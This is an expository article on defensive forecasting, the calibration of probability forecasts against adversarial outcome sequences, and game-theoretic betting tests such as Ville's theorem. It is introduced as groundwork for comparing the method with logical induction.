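# Defensive forecasting and its relation to logical induction

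## Forecasting as a repeated game, and what calibration means

Defensive forecasting is a method for producing probability forecasts that pass a chosen statistical test whatever happens. The forecaster writes the test as a betting strategy, then sets each forecast at a value where that strategy cannot make money. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) introduced the method for events with two outcomes, such as rain or no rain. Logical induction is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method, which treats probabilities as market prices and looks for prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit.

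Defensive forecasting, which can be used to predict the weather, and logical induction, which deals with theorems, both start with a forecaster who repeatedly names prices and someone else who may bet at those prices.

### The forecasting game

Two players, Forecaster and Reality, play a series of rounds. In round $n$:

1. Reality may announce side information $x_n$.
2. Forecaster announces a number $p_n$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the event of this round will happen.
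3. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

For a weather forecaster, $x_n$ might be this morning's pressure and humidity, and $y_n = 1$ might mean rain tomorrow. *Defensive Forecasting for Linear Protocols* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2005) describes $x_n$ in general as whatever information seems useful for forecasting $y_n$. It can also be empty, leaving Forecaster with only past forecasts and outcomes.

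Forecaster does not need a joint probability distribution for the whole sequence of outcomes. Forecaster may choose one and announce its conditional probabilities round by round, but only the announced forecasts count in the game. As Shafer (2007) stresses in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, nobody has to specify what the forecast in round 50 would have been if rounds 1 to 49 had gone differently.

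The game also makes no assumption about how Reality picks the outcomes. Many results in statistics assume that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and show that a method does well with high probability under that assumption. Here a guarantee has to hold for every sequence of outcomes, including sequences with no pattern and sequences designed to make the forecaster fail. The guarantee concerns only the agreement between forecasts and outcomes on the record. It does not imply that $p_n$ is near some "true" probability, which may not exist. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) likewise separates the question of whether the past is a guide to the future from the question of what an algorithm can guarantee about its own record.

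"Every sequence" doesn't specify what an adversary may know when choosing an outcome. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define two cases. An oblivious adversary fixes all the outcomes before the first round, and may know Forecaster's method but not any random choices the method will make. An adaptive adversary picks $y_n$ after seeing all the earlier forecasts and outcomes, but not $p_n$. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, consider a third case, "leaky" forecasts, in which the adversary sees $p_n$ before choosing $y_n$. The three-step game above is leaky, since Reality moves last and sees all the earlier moves.

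These differences matter only if Forecaster randomises. If Forecaster computes each forecast from the history by a fixed rule, an adversary who knows the rule can compute $p_n$ before it is announced, and can work out the entire game in advance, so hiding the forecast doesn't help Forecaster. If Forecaster instead chooses randomly between 0.3 and 0.6, an adversary who must commit before the choice is made is at a disadvantage.

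### Calibration

Calibration is the usual minimum requirement for a good forecasting record when the outcomes can be anything. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard illustration: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30 percent, about 30 percent should happen in the long run, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses.

As a formula, Forecaster is perfectly calibrated over $N$ rounds if

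$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - p_n)\,\mathbb{1}\{p_n = \alpha\} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{p_n = \alpha\}$ equals 1 in rounds where the forecast was $\alpha$ and 0 in all others. Over the rounds where it equals 1, the errors $y_n - p_n$ sum to zero exactly when the proportion of outcomes $y_n$ equal to 1 is $\alpha$.

Exact zeros are rare over a finite stretch. A forecaster who has said 0.3 only once cannot have seen 30 percent of one event. So the literature measures how far the record is from perfect, by adding up the sizes of the sums:

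$$E_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - p_n)\,\mathbb{1}\{p_n = \alpha\}\right|.$$

The outer sum runs over the values Forecaster has used. Long-run calibration means that $E_N$ goes to 0 as $N$ grows. Foster and Hart include the factor $1/N$, while Ji and Gu report the total without it. A total that grows like $\sqrt{N}$ still implies long-run calibration, because the error per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

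This example applies the definition to three imaginary forecasters over ten days of weather. Anna has some skill. Ben forecasts 0 on the first day and the previous day's outcome on each later day. Carla always forecasts 0.5.

| Day | Rain ($y_n$) | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
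| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anna forecast 0.8 on days 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and it rained on four of those five. The errors are 0.2 four times and −0.8 once, which add to zero. She forecast 0.2 on the other five days and it rained on one of them, so those errors cancel too. Her $E_{10}$ is 0. Carla's is also 0, since it rained on five days out of ten.

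Ben does very badly. It rained on one of the five days when he was certain of rain, and on four of the five when he was certain it would be dry. The two sums are −4 and 4, so $E_{10} = 0.8$.

The exact definition is sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. If Carla had forecast 0.5001 on the first day, 0.5002 on the second, and so on, every day would have formed its own group and her error would have jumped from 0 to about 0.5, although nobody could tell the two sets of forecasts apart in practice. Ji and Gu give this example in general form. The exact definition also keeps nearly equal forecasts separate when their errors would cancel if grouped together. Foster and Hart imagine 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 percent, 10 of them rainy, and 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 percent, 80 of them rainy. These forecasts are very poorly calibrated by the exact definition, but perfectly calibrated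 if rounded to 30 percent, since it rained on 90 of the 300 days. Vovk and colleagues accordingly state calibration for rounds in which $p_n$ is close to a given value, provided there are enough such rounds.

### Agreement on average and agreement at each forecast

Ben's failure is easy to miss because his ten forecasts average 0.5, exactly the fraction of days on which it rained. Vovk and colleagues borrow two terms from meteorology to distinguish being right on average from being calibrated. Forecasts are unbiased "in the large" if the average of all the errors, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (y_n - p_n)$, tends to zero. They are unbiased "in the small", or calibrated, if the errors also average out among the rounds with about the same forecast.

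Unbiasedness in the large is nearly worthless as a standard, because Ben's rule always achieves it. Perdomo and Recht show this by comparing the sum of the forecasts, $0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{N-1}$, with the sum of the outcomes, $y_1 + \dots + y_N$. The sums differ only by $y_N$, so the averages differ by $y_N/N$, which is at most $1/N$. If rainy and dry days alternated, starting with rain, Ben would be wrong every day, but his average forecast would still be within $1/N$ of the average outcome.

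Calibration does catch Ben. But there are things it does not catch, and Carla is one of them. She has a perfect score and her forecasts are no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure what she lacks by splitting up the Brier score, the average of $(y_n - p_n)^2$, which is lower for better forecasts. It is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{B} = \mathcal{K} + \mathcal{R}.$$

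Both are computed by sorting the rounds into bins, one for each forecast value. $\mathcal{K}$, the calibration part, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the proportion of 1s in its bin. ($E_N$ uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, but one goes to zero exactly when the other does.) $\mathcal{R}$, the refinement part, is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins, which is small when the outcomes within each bin are mostly the same.

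| | Calibration part $\mathcal{K}$ | Refinement part $\mathcal{R}$ | Brier score $\mathcal{B}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ben has the same refinement as Anna. His rule happened to sort these ten days into a mostly wet bin and a mostly dry bin, but he put the wrong label on each. If we changed his 1s to 0.2 and his 0s to 0.8, he would score exactly as she does. We can only choose those labels with hindsight, though, and the ten days were picked to make the point. Carla puts all the days in one bin, so no relabelling can help her.

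Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomising forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes from this that calibration alone cannot separate real expertise from an uninformative procedure. No procedure can guarantee a good Brier score on every sequence. For example, if the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, the variance inside any large bin is close to 1/4, and no forecaster can expect to score better than that in the long run. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score, though they still consider calibration a useful property of forecasts.

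Another way to make the test stricter is to use the side information $x_n$. Vovk and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring $x_n$, however much it would have helped. Shafer therefore pairs calibration with what he calls resolution, which requires the frequency to match the forecast even among only those rounds where $p_n$ is close to some value and $x_n$ is also close to some value. Carla would fail this test if $x_n$ contained anything like what Anna knows.

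### A probability as a price

All of these checks can be restated as bets. Suppose that in each round there is a ticket that pays $y_n$, that is, 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and that Forecaster must trade the ticket at the price $p_n$ with anyone who wishes. A bettor who buys $s$ tickets pays $sp$ and receives $sy$, and so gains

$$s(y - p).$$

The number $s$ need not be whole, and a negative $s$ means that the bettor sells tickets. At $p = 0.3$, a bettor who buys ten tickets gains 7 if it rains and loses 3 if it stays dry. A bettor who sells ten tickets ($s = -10$) collects 3 at the start and pays out 10 if it rains, and so gains 3 on a dry day and loses 7 on a wet one. Forecaster quotes the same price for buying and selling and does not choose which side to take, so the price can express Forecaster's opinion of how likely rain is. If the event really had probability $q$,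 the expected gain from $s$ tickets would be $s(q-p)$, which a bettor could make positive by buying or selling unless $p = q$.

Suppose a bettor buys one ticket every time the forecast is $\alpha$ and otherwise stays out. The bettor's total gain is the sum of $y_n - p_n$ over those rounds, which calibration requires to vanish. Against Anna, this bettor breaks even at both of her prices. Against Ben, a bettor who sells one ticket whenever he quotes 1 and buys one whenever he quotes 0 gains 8 over the ten days.

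Whether a bettor can profit from Carla's forecasts depends on what the bettor knows. Someone who bets the same way every day breaks even against her. Someone who has seen Anna's forecasts can buy from Carla on Anna's 0.8 days and sell to her on Anna's 0.2 days, gaining 1.5 on each group of days, or 3 in all. Betting can therefore reveal the weakness that calibration could not detect, provided some bettor's strategy uses the relevant information. In Vovk and colleagues' game, a third player, Skeptic, does the betting, and growth in Skeptic's capital counts as evidence against the forecasts.

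### Prices for unproven sentences

A ticket can also pay out on a mathematical statement, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. The digit is not random, and observing the world would not help to settle the claim, but a person who has not done the computation is uncertain about it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, which is resolved by thinking more, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about, say, a coin toss one has not seen. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If the claim is true, it follows logically from $1+1=2$, and the laws of probability require anything that follows from a statement to be at least as probable as the statement itself. A perfect Bayesian would thus have to be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$. Real reasoners have limited time to compute, and their probabilities can still be interpreted as prices.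 A probability of 50 percent for a sentence means that the reasoner will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Calibration also applies to mathematical statements, and Garrabrant and colleagues list it among the properties a good reasoner about mathematics should have. For digits far out in $\pi$ that the reasoner has no quick way to compute, a sensible price for "this digit is a 7" is about 10 cents.

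In both settings, a forecaster must set prices before the answers are known, facing bettors who may be cleverer or better informed. Defensive forecasting and logical induction both work out how the bettors would respond to each possible price, then choose a price at which that response does no harm. The questions are whether the two constructions are one idea applied to different material, what each guarantees, and in what sense defensive forecasting is a precursor of logical induction.

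## Why no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence

No deterministic rule for turning the history so far into Forecaster's next forecast is calibrated on every sequence Reality could produce, if calibration is checked exactly. The proof dates from 1985 and takes a few lines.

A Bayesian forecaster takes all its forecasts from one starting distribution over sequences of outcomes. Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster must assign probability 1 to ending up calibrated, but it can still fail on sequences that it gave no chance of happening. Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some starting distribution would succeed on every sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none does. In its example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is $x$, it rains with probability $f(x)$, where $f$ has no fixed point ($f(x)$ never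 equals $x$). One such function adds 1/2 to every forecast up to 1/2 and turns any larger $x$ into $1-x$. If the forecaster says $a$ on infinitely many days, the fraction of rainy days among them approaches $f(a)$ instead of $a$, so the forecaster is not calibrated.

Dawid's comment on the article, also from 1985, contains a simpler construction with no chance in it, which Vovk and colleagues describe as the standard counterexample. It has four premises:

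1. Forecaster's rule is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same forecast.
2. Reality knows $p_n$ when choosing $y_n$, either by seeing it or by computing it from the rule.
3. Reality may choose any outcome. In particular, Reality may play 1 when $p_n < 0.5$ and 0 otherwise.
4. The check separates forecasts just below 0.5 from forecasts of 0.5 and above.

If $p_n < 0.5$, the error $y_n - p_n$ is $1 - p_n$, which is more than 0.5. Otherwise it is $-p_n$, which is $-0.5$ or lower. Rounds with the same forecast always have the same outcome, so errors never cancel within a group of such rounds, and the calibration error $E_N$ is at least 0.5 for every $N$. The failure shows up even if we sort the rounds into only two bins, one for forecasts below 0.5 and one for the rest, because all the rainy rounds land in the first bin and all the dry ones in the second.

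### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule forecasts (ones so far + 1)/(rounds so far + 2). It is a sensible rule for tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Against Dawid's Reality it does this:

| Round | Ones so far | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
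| 6 | 2 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 1 | 0.571 |

The pattern continues forever. The forecast is 0.5 in every odd round, and the outcome is 0. In round $2m$ the forecast is $m/(2m+1)$, which is below 0.5, and the outcome is 1. After six rounds $E_N$ is 0.556, and it never drops below 0.5.

But the forecasts approach 0.5, and half the outcomes are 1s. In round 1000 the forecast is 0.4995. Laplace's rule therefore looks right if we check only the long-run frequency. The sequence simply alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Forecaster could switch to a rule that detects alternation, but Dawid's recipe would then produce a different sequence, on which the new rule fails.

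### Randomising the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998) kept the exact calibration check but let the forecasting rule be randomised. They proved that for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a randomised procedure whose expected calibration error is at most $\varepsilon$ in the long run, whatever Reality does. Reality is an adaptive adversary that may know the probability of each possible forecast but must choose the outcome before the forecast is drawn. If the forecast could fall on either side of 0.5, Reality therefore cannot follow the strategy of playing 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

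Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper without review because this result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report. He also writes out a short proof that he proposed in 1995 at a lecture by Foster in Jerusalem.

The proof starts with an easier problem, in which Forecaster knows Reality's strategy. The strategy may involve random choices and may depend on past forecasts. In each round Forecaster can then compute the probability that Reality will play 1, given everything so far, and announce that probability rounded to one of $N$ evenly spaced values. Two things can still go wrong:

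- Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, and so adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the calibration error.
- Outcomes can differ from their probabilities by luck. Given the past, each such deviation has mean zero and variance at most 1/4, so over the $n$ rounds with a given forecast their sum has an expected size of at most about $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}$. Adding up the $N$ groups, which share $T$ rounds between them, gives at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{NT}$, or $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{N/T}$ per round.

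When $T = N^3$, the contribution from luck is also at most $1/(2N)$, so the expected calibration error is at most $1/N$. With ten possible forecasts and a thousand rounds, the error is at most 0.1 in expectation.

So far Forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of Reality, but a different reply to each. Forecaster needs one strategy that works against all of them. In general, having a reply to each strategy doesn't guarantee that such a strategy exists. Hart's illustration is that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. In this game, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 provides the guarantee. The theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many complete plans of play and may choose among them at random. If one player can achieve a certain payoff in reply to each random strategy of the other, then that player has a single random strategy that achieves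 it against all of them. The forecasting game is finite because it has a grid of $N$ forecasts and a fixed number of rounds, so the theorem applies, with a low calibration error as the payoff.

Both conditions matter. In a game where each player names a whole number and the higher number wins, every number has a winning reply, but no number beats all the others. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other doesn't, each choice has a winning reply, but no single choice wins against both heads and tails, so the players have to randomise.

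The minimax proof shows that a calibrated strategy exists but does not construct one. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an explicit procedure for events with two outcomes. The procedure either announces one grid value or chooses randomly between two neighbouring ones.

Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, point out that randomising has a practical drawback. The forecast has to stay hidden until Reality has decided, which is awkward for a forecaster whose job is to publish it. This matters less for weather than for the many events that depend on the decisions of people, who can read the forecast first.

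### Smoothing the check

Kakade and Foster instead let Forecaster keep a deterministic rule and announce every forecast. They give up the fourth premise, the sharp line at 0.5. Most ways of checking calibration fit the pattern

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w(p_n)\,(y_n - p_n) \to 0,$$

where $w$ is a test function, which gives each round a weight between 0 and 1 depending on its forecast. To check the forecasts in an interval, we would set $w$ to 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. Kakade and Foster allow only test functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that $w(p)$ changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in $p$. They prove that some deterministic rule passes every such test on every sequence. They call this weak calibration. Foster and Hart work with an essentially equivalent condition under the name smooth calibration, and consider it the more natural of the two. One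 of their examples of a smooth weight is the tent function, which is 1 at a chosen forecast and falls in a straight line to 0 on either side.

We can try this on Laplace's rule with Dawid's sequence. If $w$ is 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for the rest, the average weighted error over the first 1000 rounds is about 0.25, and it stays near that value. If $w$ is instead a tent function that peaks at 0.5 and reaches 0 at 0.4 and 0.6, the late forecasts in even rounds get almost the same weight as the forecasts of exactly 0.5, so the errors of the two groups nearly cancel. The average weighted error over 1000 rounds is then about 0.006 in absolute value, and it tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

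A rule that is calibrated on one sequence may not be calibrated on another. Foster and Hart make this point about an even simpler rule, which alternates between forecasts of 50.01 percent and 49.99 percent. Dawid's Reality responds with alternating dry and rainy days, and the forecasts are smoothly calibrated, but another Reality could easily defeat this rule. Foster and Hart's theorem, like Kakade and Foster's, provides a single deterministic rule that works against every strategy.

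The impossibility proof fails when the check is smooth because the proof depends on a jump in Reality's response to the forecast. Any continuous function from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point, so if Reality's chance of playing 1 varied continuously with the forecast, some forecast would equal that chance and be correct. Oakes's function therefore has to jump somewhere, and Dawid's Reality jumps from 1 to 0 at the forecast 0.5. A smooth test function gives almost the same weight to forecasts just below and just above the jump, so it adds together errors that must stay separate for the counterexample to work.

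### Whether smooth calibration changes the subject

This solution lowers the standard of calibration. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts which are calibrated in the exact sense also pass the continuous version, but Dawid's sequence shows that the reverse fails. The difference can hurt people who act on the forecasts. On Dawid's sequence, someone who carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is 0.5 or higher is wrong every day, carrying it when it is dry and getting wet when it rains. Someone who ignored the forecasts and always carried an umbrella would be right half the time.

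Vovk and colleagues reply that nobody can see the difference between the two standards. If a defensive forecaster faces Dawid's Reality, its forecasts tend to 0.5, and an observer who can measure them only with finite precision cannot tell that they are miscalibrated. Laplace's rule illustrates this, since all its forecasts from round 100 onwards are 0.50 to two decimal places and it rains on half the days.

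The finite-precision reply is convincing only when Forecaster uses more decimals than the observer reads and Reality exploits the extra digits. If Forecaster announced two-decimal forecasts, the rounded rule would itself be deterministic, and Reality could play against the rounded numbers. Some days would have a forecast of 0.49 and rain, others a forecast of 0.50 and no rain, and anyone could see the failure.

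Foster and Hart argue from how people use forecasts. When the forecast is close to the point where carrying an umbrella becomes worthwhile, carrying one and leaving it at home have about the same expected loss, so there is little reason to switch abruptly from never carrying it to always carrying it. Someone who switches gradually, by choosing at random near that point, needs to know the forecast only approximately. On Dawid's sequence, a person who tosses a coin whenever the forecast is near 0.5 is right about half the time, as is a person who always carries an umbrella.

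So the smooth check does not protect people with sharp cutoffs against a Reality that reacts to tiny differences in the forecast. In return, Forecaster can publish each forecast before Reality moves and still have a guarantee, a tradeoff Foster and Hart consider well worth making. Kakade and Foster show that a user who insists on the exact check can come close to passing it by privately rounding the published forecasts at random.

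### Randomising as a way of smoothing

Randomising and smoothing therefore seem closely related. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives randomising from smoothing.

Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. Dawid's Reality makes this bet win at least 0.5 in every round, and no single forecast can prevent it. A blurred version of the bet reduces the number of tickets linearly from 1 to −1 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. This version is continuous and reaches zero at 0.5, so a forecast of 0.5 would neutralise it. Because Skeptic is still making the original bet, Forecaster instead draws 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. Skeptic then buys half the time and sells half the time, holding zero tickets on average, just as in the blurred bet at 0.5. Whether or not it rains, Skeptic is equally likely to gain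 0.51 or lose 0.49, so the expected gain is 0.01.

Vovk's proof does this for any bet, even one that changes abruptly with the forecast. It replaces the bet with a continuous average of its values at nearby forecasts, finds a forecast at which the averaged bet gains almost nothing, and uses the weights in that average as the probabilities of drawing each nearby forecast. With two outcomes, Forecaster never needs to draw from more than two forecasts, and these can be arbitrarily close together. Forecaster can keep Skeptic's total expected gain below any chosen amount by shrinking the gap between them quickly enough from round to round.

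*Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) removes even this small random choice by changing the game. Forecaster announces two nearby forecasts, and the calibration check uses whichever is better once the outcome is known. This restores a deterministic guarantee, but Forecaster no longer commits to a single price.

In the example above, Skeptic kept an expected gain of 0.01 per round, half the gap between 0.49 and 0.51. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that a gain of this size is unavoidable if the gap never shrinks. Suppose the possible forecasts in each round are at least $\Delta$ apart. Reality looks at the distribution of the coming forecast, without needing to know the draw, and plays 0 if the forecast is more likely than not to be above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

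Suppose Skeptic sells one ticket when the forecast is above 0.5 and buys one otherwise. Let $p^+$ be the lowest possible forecast above 0.5 and $p^-$ the highest possible forecast that isn't. When Reality plays 0, Skeptic sells with probability above one half and gains at least $p^+$; otherwise Skeptic buys and loses at most $p^-$. The expected gain is therefore at least $\frac{1}{2}(p^+ - p^-)$, which is at least $\Delta/2$. The same bound holds when Reality plays 1. If the random draws obey the law of large numbers, the average error in one of the two groups, taken over all rounds, has absolute value at least $\Delta/4$ infinitely often.

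This is compatible with Foster and Vohra's theorem, which allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For forecasts in whole percentages, V'yugin's bound is only 0.0025. Adding the errors of both groups gives a lower bound of $\Delta/2$ on the total calibration error. Foster and Hart's procedure for two outcomes achieves exactly this bound, with an error of $1/(2N)$ on a grid with spacing $1/N$. To bring the error to zero, a randomising forecaster must use finer and finer forecasts as the game goes on.

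## Betting as a test of forecasts, and the defensive forecasting theorem

Defensive forecasting needs a test in the form of a bet, and Skeptic supplies it. In the game of Vovk and colleagues, Skeptic starts with capital $\mathcal{K}_0 = 1$. In round $n$, after Forecaster announces $p_n$ and before Reality announces $y_n$, Skeptic announces a stake $s_n$, the number of tickets to buy (or, if negative, to sell) at the price $p_n$. The outcome then changes the capital to

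$$\mathcal{K}_n = \mathcal{K}_{n-1} + s_n(y_n - p_n).$$

Skeptic may only choose stakes that keep the capital at zero or above, whatever Reality plays. With a capital of 2 and a price of 0.4, Skeptic can buy at most 5 tickets, which cost 2 altogether, or sell at most 3.33, since each ticket sold loses 0.6 if the event happens.

If a bettor could borrow without limit, winning would not be evidence against the forecasts. The bettor could bet 1 on a fair coin, double the bet after every loss, and stop at the first win, finishing 1 ahead with probability 1. A bettor who starts with 1 and can't borrow would have nothing left to bet after losing the first bet.

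### Why growth is evidence

Suppose that a probability distribution $P$ really does generate the outcomes, and that each forecast is the conditional probability of a 1 given the past. Every stake then has an expected gain of zero, since the price equals the true probability, and the expected capital stays at 1 however Skeptic bets. Mathematicians call a process with this property (its expected next value is always its present value) a martingale. Because the capital also can't go below zero, it rarely gets large:

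$$P\left(\mathcal{K}_n \ge C \text{ for some } n\right) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

To see why, suppose Skeptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $C$. The expected capital is still 1. If Skeptic reaches $C$ with probability $q$, those cases contribute at least $qC$ to the expectation, and the other cases contribute at least zero, so $qC \le 1$.

If the forecasts are right, Skeptic has at most a 5 percent chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This follows from what Vovk and colleagues call Doob's inequality. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it Ville's inequality and credits it to the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. The bound covers the whole game, so Skeptic may check the capital after every round and stop when it is high. An ordinary significance test, designed for a fixed number of observations, loses its guarantee if the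 statistician keeps checking the results and stops when they look significant.

The forecasting game may have no probability distribution $P$, so Shafer takes a betting rule as the basic principle. He adapts an idea named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin Cournot: an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. In Shafer's version, a betting strategy that never risks bankruptcy will not multiply its capital by a large factor. If Skeptic has such a strategy and it does multiply his capital by a large factor, we reject the forecasts.

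### Ville's theorem

In a standard statistical test of $P$, we pick an event $A$ with a small probability under $P$, and reject $P$ if $A$ happens. Ville proved that Skeptic can run the same kind of test by betting. If $P(A) < \varepsilon$, Skeptic has a strategy whose capital eventually stays above $1/\varepsilon$ whenever $A$ happens.

When the game has a fixed number of rounds, the strategy is easy to write down. After a history $h$, Skeptic arranges to have the capital

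$$\mathcal{K}(h) = \frac{P(A \mid h)}{P(A)}.$$

Skeptic's capital is 1 at the start, and at the end it is $1/P(A)$ if $A$ has happened and 0 if it hasn't. To produce this capital, Skeptic stakes $\mathcal{K}(h1) - \mathcal{K}(h0)$, the difference between the capital Skeptic wants after a 1 and after a 0.

For example, let $A$ be the event that three tosses of a fair coin all come out the same, which has probability 1/4. The first toss doesn't change the probability of $A$, so Skeptic doesn't bet on it. Skeptic then stakes everything on the second toss matching the first and, if it does, stakes everything on the third toss matching them. The capital goes from 1 to 2 to 4 if $A$ happens, and otherwise drops to 0. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) states the general result for coin tosses: for any set containing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all sequences of length $N$, some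 betting strategy reaches capital $1/\varepsilon$ on every sequence in the set.

If $A$ has probability zero, Skeptic can become infinitely rich whenever $A$ happens. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to tests of a whole family of distributions. A single martingale may not be enough for such a test, so the paper uses a more general measure of accumulated evidence, the e-process.

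Ville was answering Richard von Mises, who had proposed that a sequence is random if no gambler can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency of 1s. Von Mises's gambler only decides when to bet. Ville showed that a sequence can pass every such check and still let a gambler get rich by also varying the amount and direction of the bets. The calibration check in the earlier sections is the kind von Mises used, since it consists of picking out the rounds with a given forecast and measuring the frequency of 1s in them. Betting can express that check and many others.

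Ville's theorem is limited in practice because the strategy above uses $P(A \mid h)$, which depends on what $P$ implies about all the remaining rounds, while Forecaster announces only the probability for the next one. To test Forecaster, we need a strategy that uses only the record so far.

### A bet on the average error

Vovk and colleagues use a very simple strategy of this kind. Skeptic chooses a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5 and always buys $\varepsilon \mathcal{K}_{n-1}$ tickets. Each round then multiplies the capital by $1 + \varepsilon(y_n - p_n)$, which is never less than one half, so bankruptcy is impossible. After $n$ rounds

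$$\mathcal{K}_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \varepsilon(y_i - p_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose that the capital is at most $C$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\bigl(1 + \varepsilon(y_i - p_i)\bigr) \le \ln C.$$

When $|t| \le 0.5$, $\ln(1+t)$ is at least $t - t^2$, so

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i) - \varepsilon^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)^2 \le \ln C.$$

No squared error is more than 1, so the second sum is at most $n$. Moving it to the right and dividing by $\varepsilon n$ gives

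$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i) \le \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n} + \varepsilon.$$

If Skeptic doesn't get rich, the outcomes can't have exceeded the forecasts by much on average. This holds however Reality chooses the outcomes.

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Forecaster always says 0.5, and 70 percent of the outcomes are 1s. A 1 multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a 0 multiplies it by 0.95. After 500 rounds the capital is $1.05^{350} \times 0.95^{150}$, or about 12,000, regardless of the order of the outcomes. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of the capital ever reaching that level would have been at most about 1 in 12,000. If half the outcomes had been 1s, as forecast, Skeptic would have lost money and finished with 0.53.

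The bound also limits the average error when Skeptic's capital stays small. If the capital is no more than 20 after 500 rounds, the average error is at most $3.0/50 + 0.1$, or 0.16. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the second term but raises the first, so small errors take longer to detect.

To catch forecasts that are too high, Skeptic sells $\varepsilon\mathcal{K}_{n-1}$ tickets instead. To catch both kinds of error, Skeptic splits the starting capital into two accounts and runs one strategy in each. Skeptic can also open accounts for a sequence of values of $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero, giving each account a share of the starting capital. If the total capital stays bounded, so does every account, and the average error must tend to zero. This is the betting version of the strong law of large numbers. If a distribution $P$ generates the outcomes, unbounded capital has probability zero,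 so the average error tends to zero with probability one, which is the usual version of the law.

### A bet on calibration near one value

Testing calibration requires checking each group of rounds with similar forecasts separately. Let $I$ be a continuous bump, such as a narrow tent function, that peaks at 1 for some forecast $p^*$. Skeptic now buys $\varepsilon I(p_n)\mathcal{K}_{n-1}$ tickets, betting at full strength when the forecast is $p^*$, more weakly when it is nearby, and not at all when it is far away.

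The derivation is the same as before, with $I(p_i)(y_i - p_i)$ in place of $y_i - p_i$. Since $I$ lies between 0 and 1, $I^2$ is at most $I$, and the result is

$$\frac{\sum_i I(p_i)(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i I(p_i)} \le \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon\sum_i I(p_i)} + \varepsilon.$$

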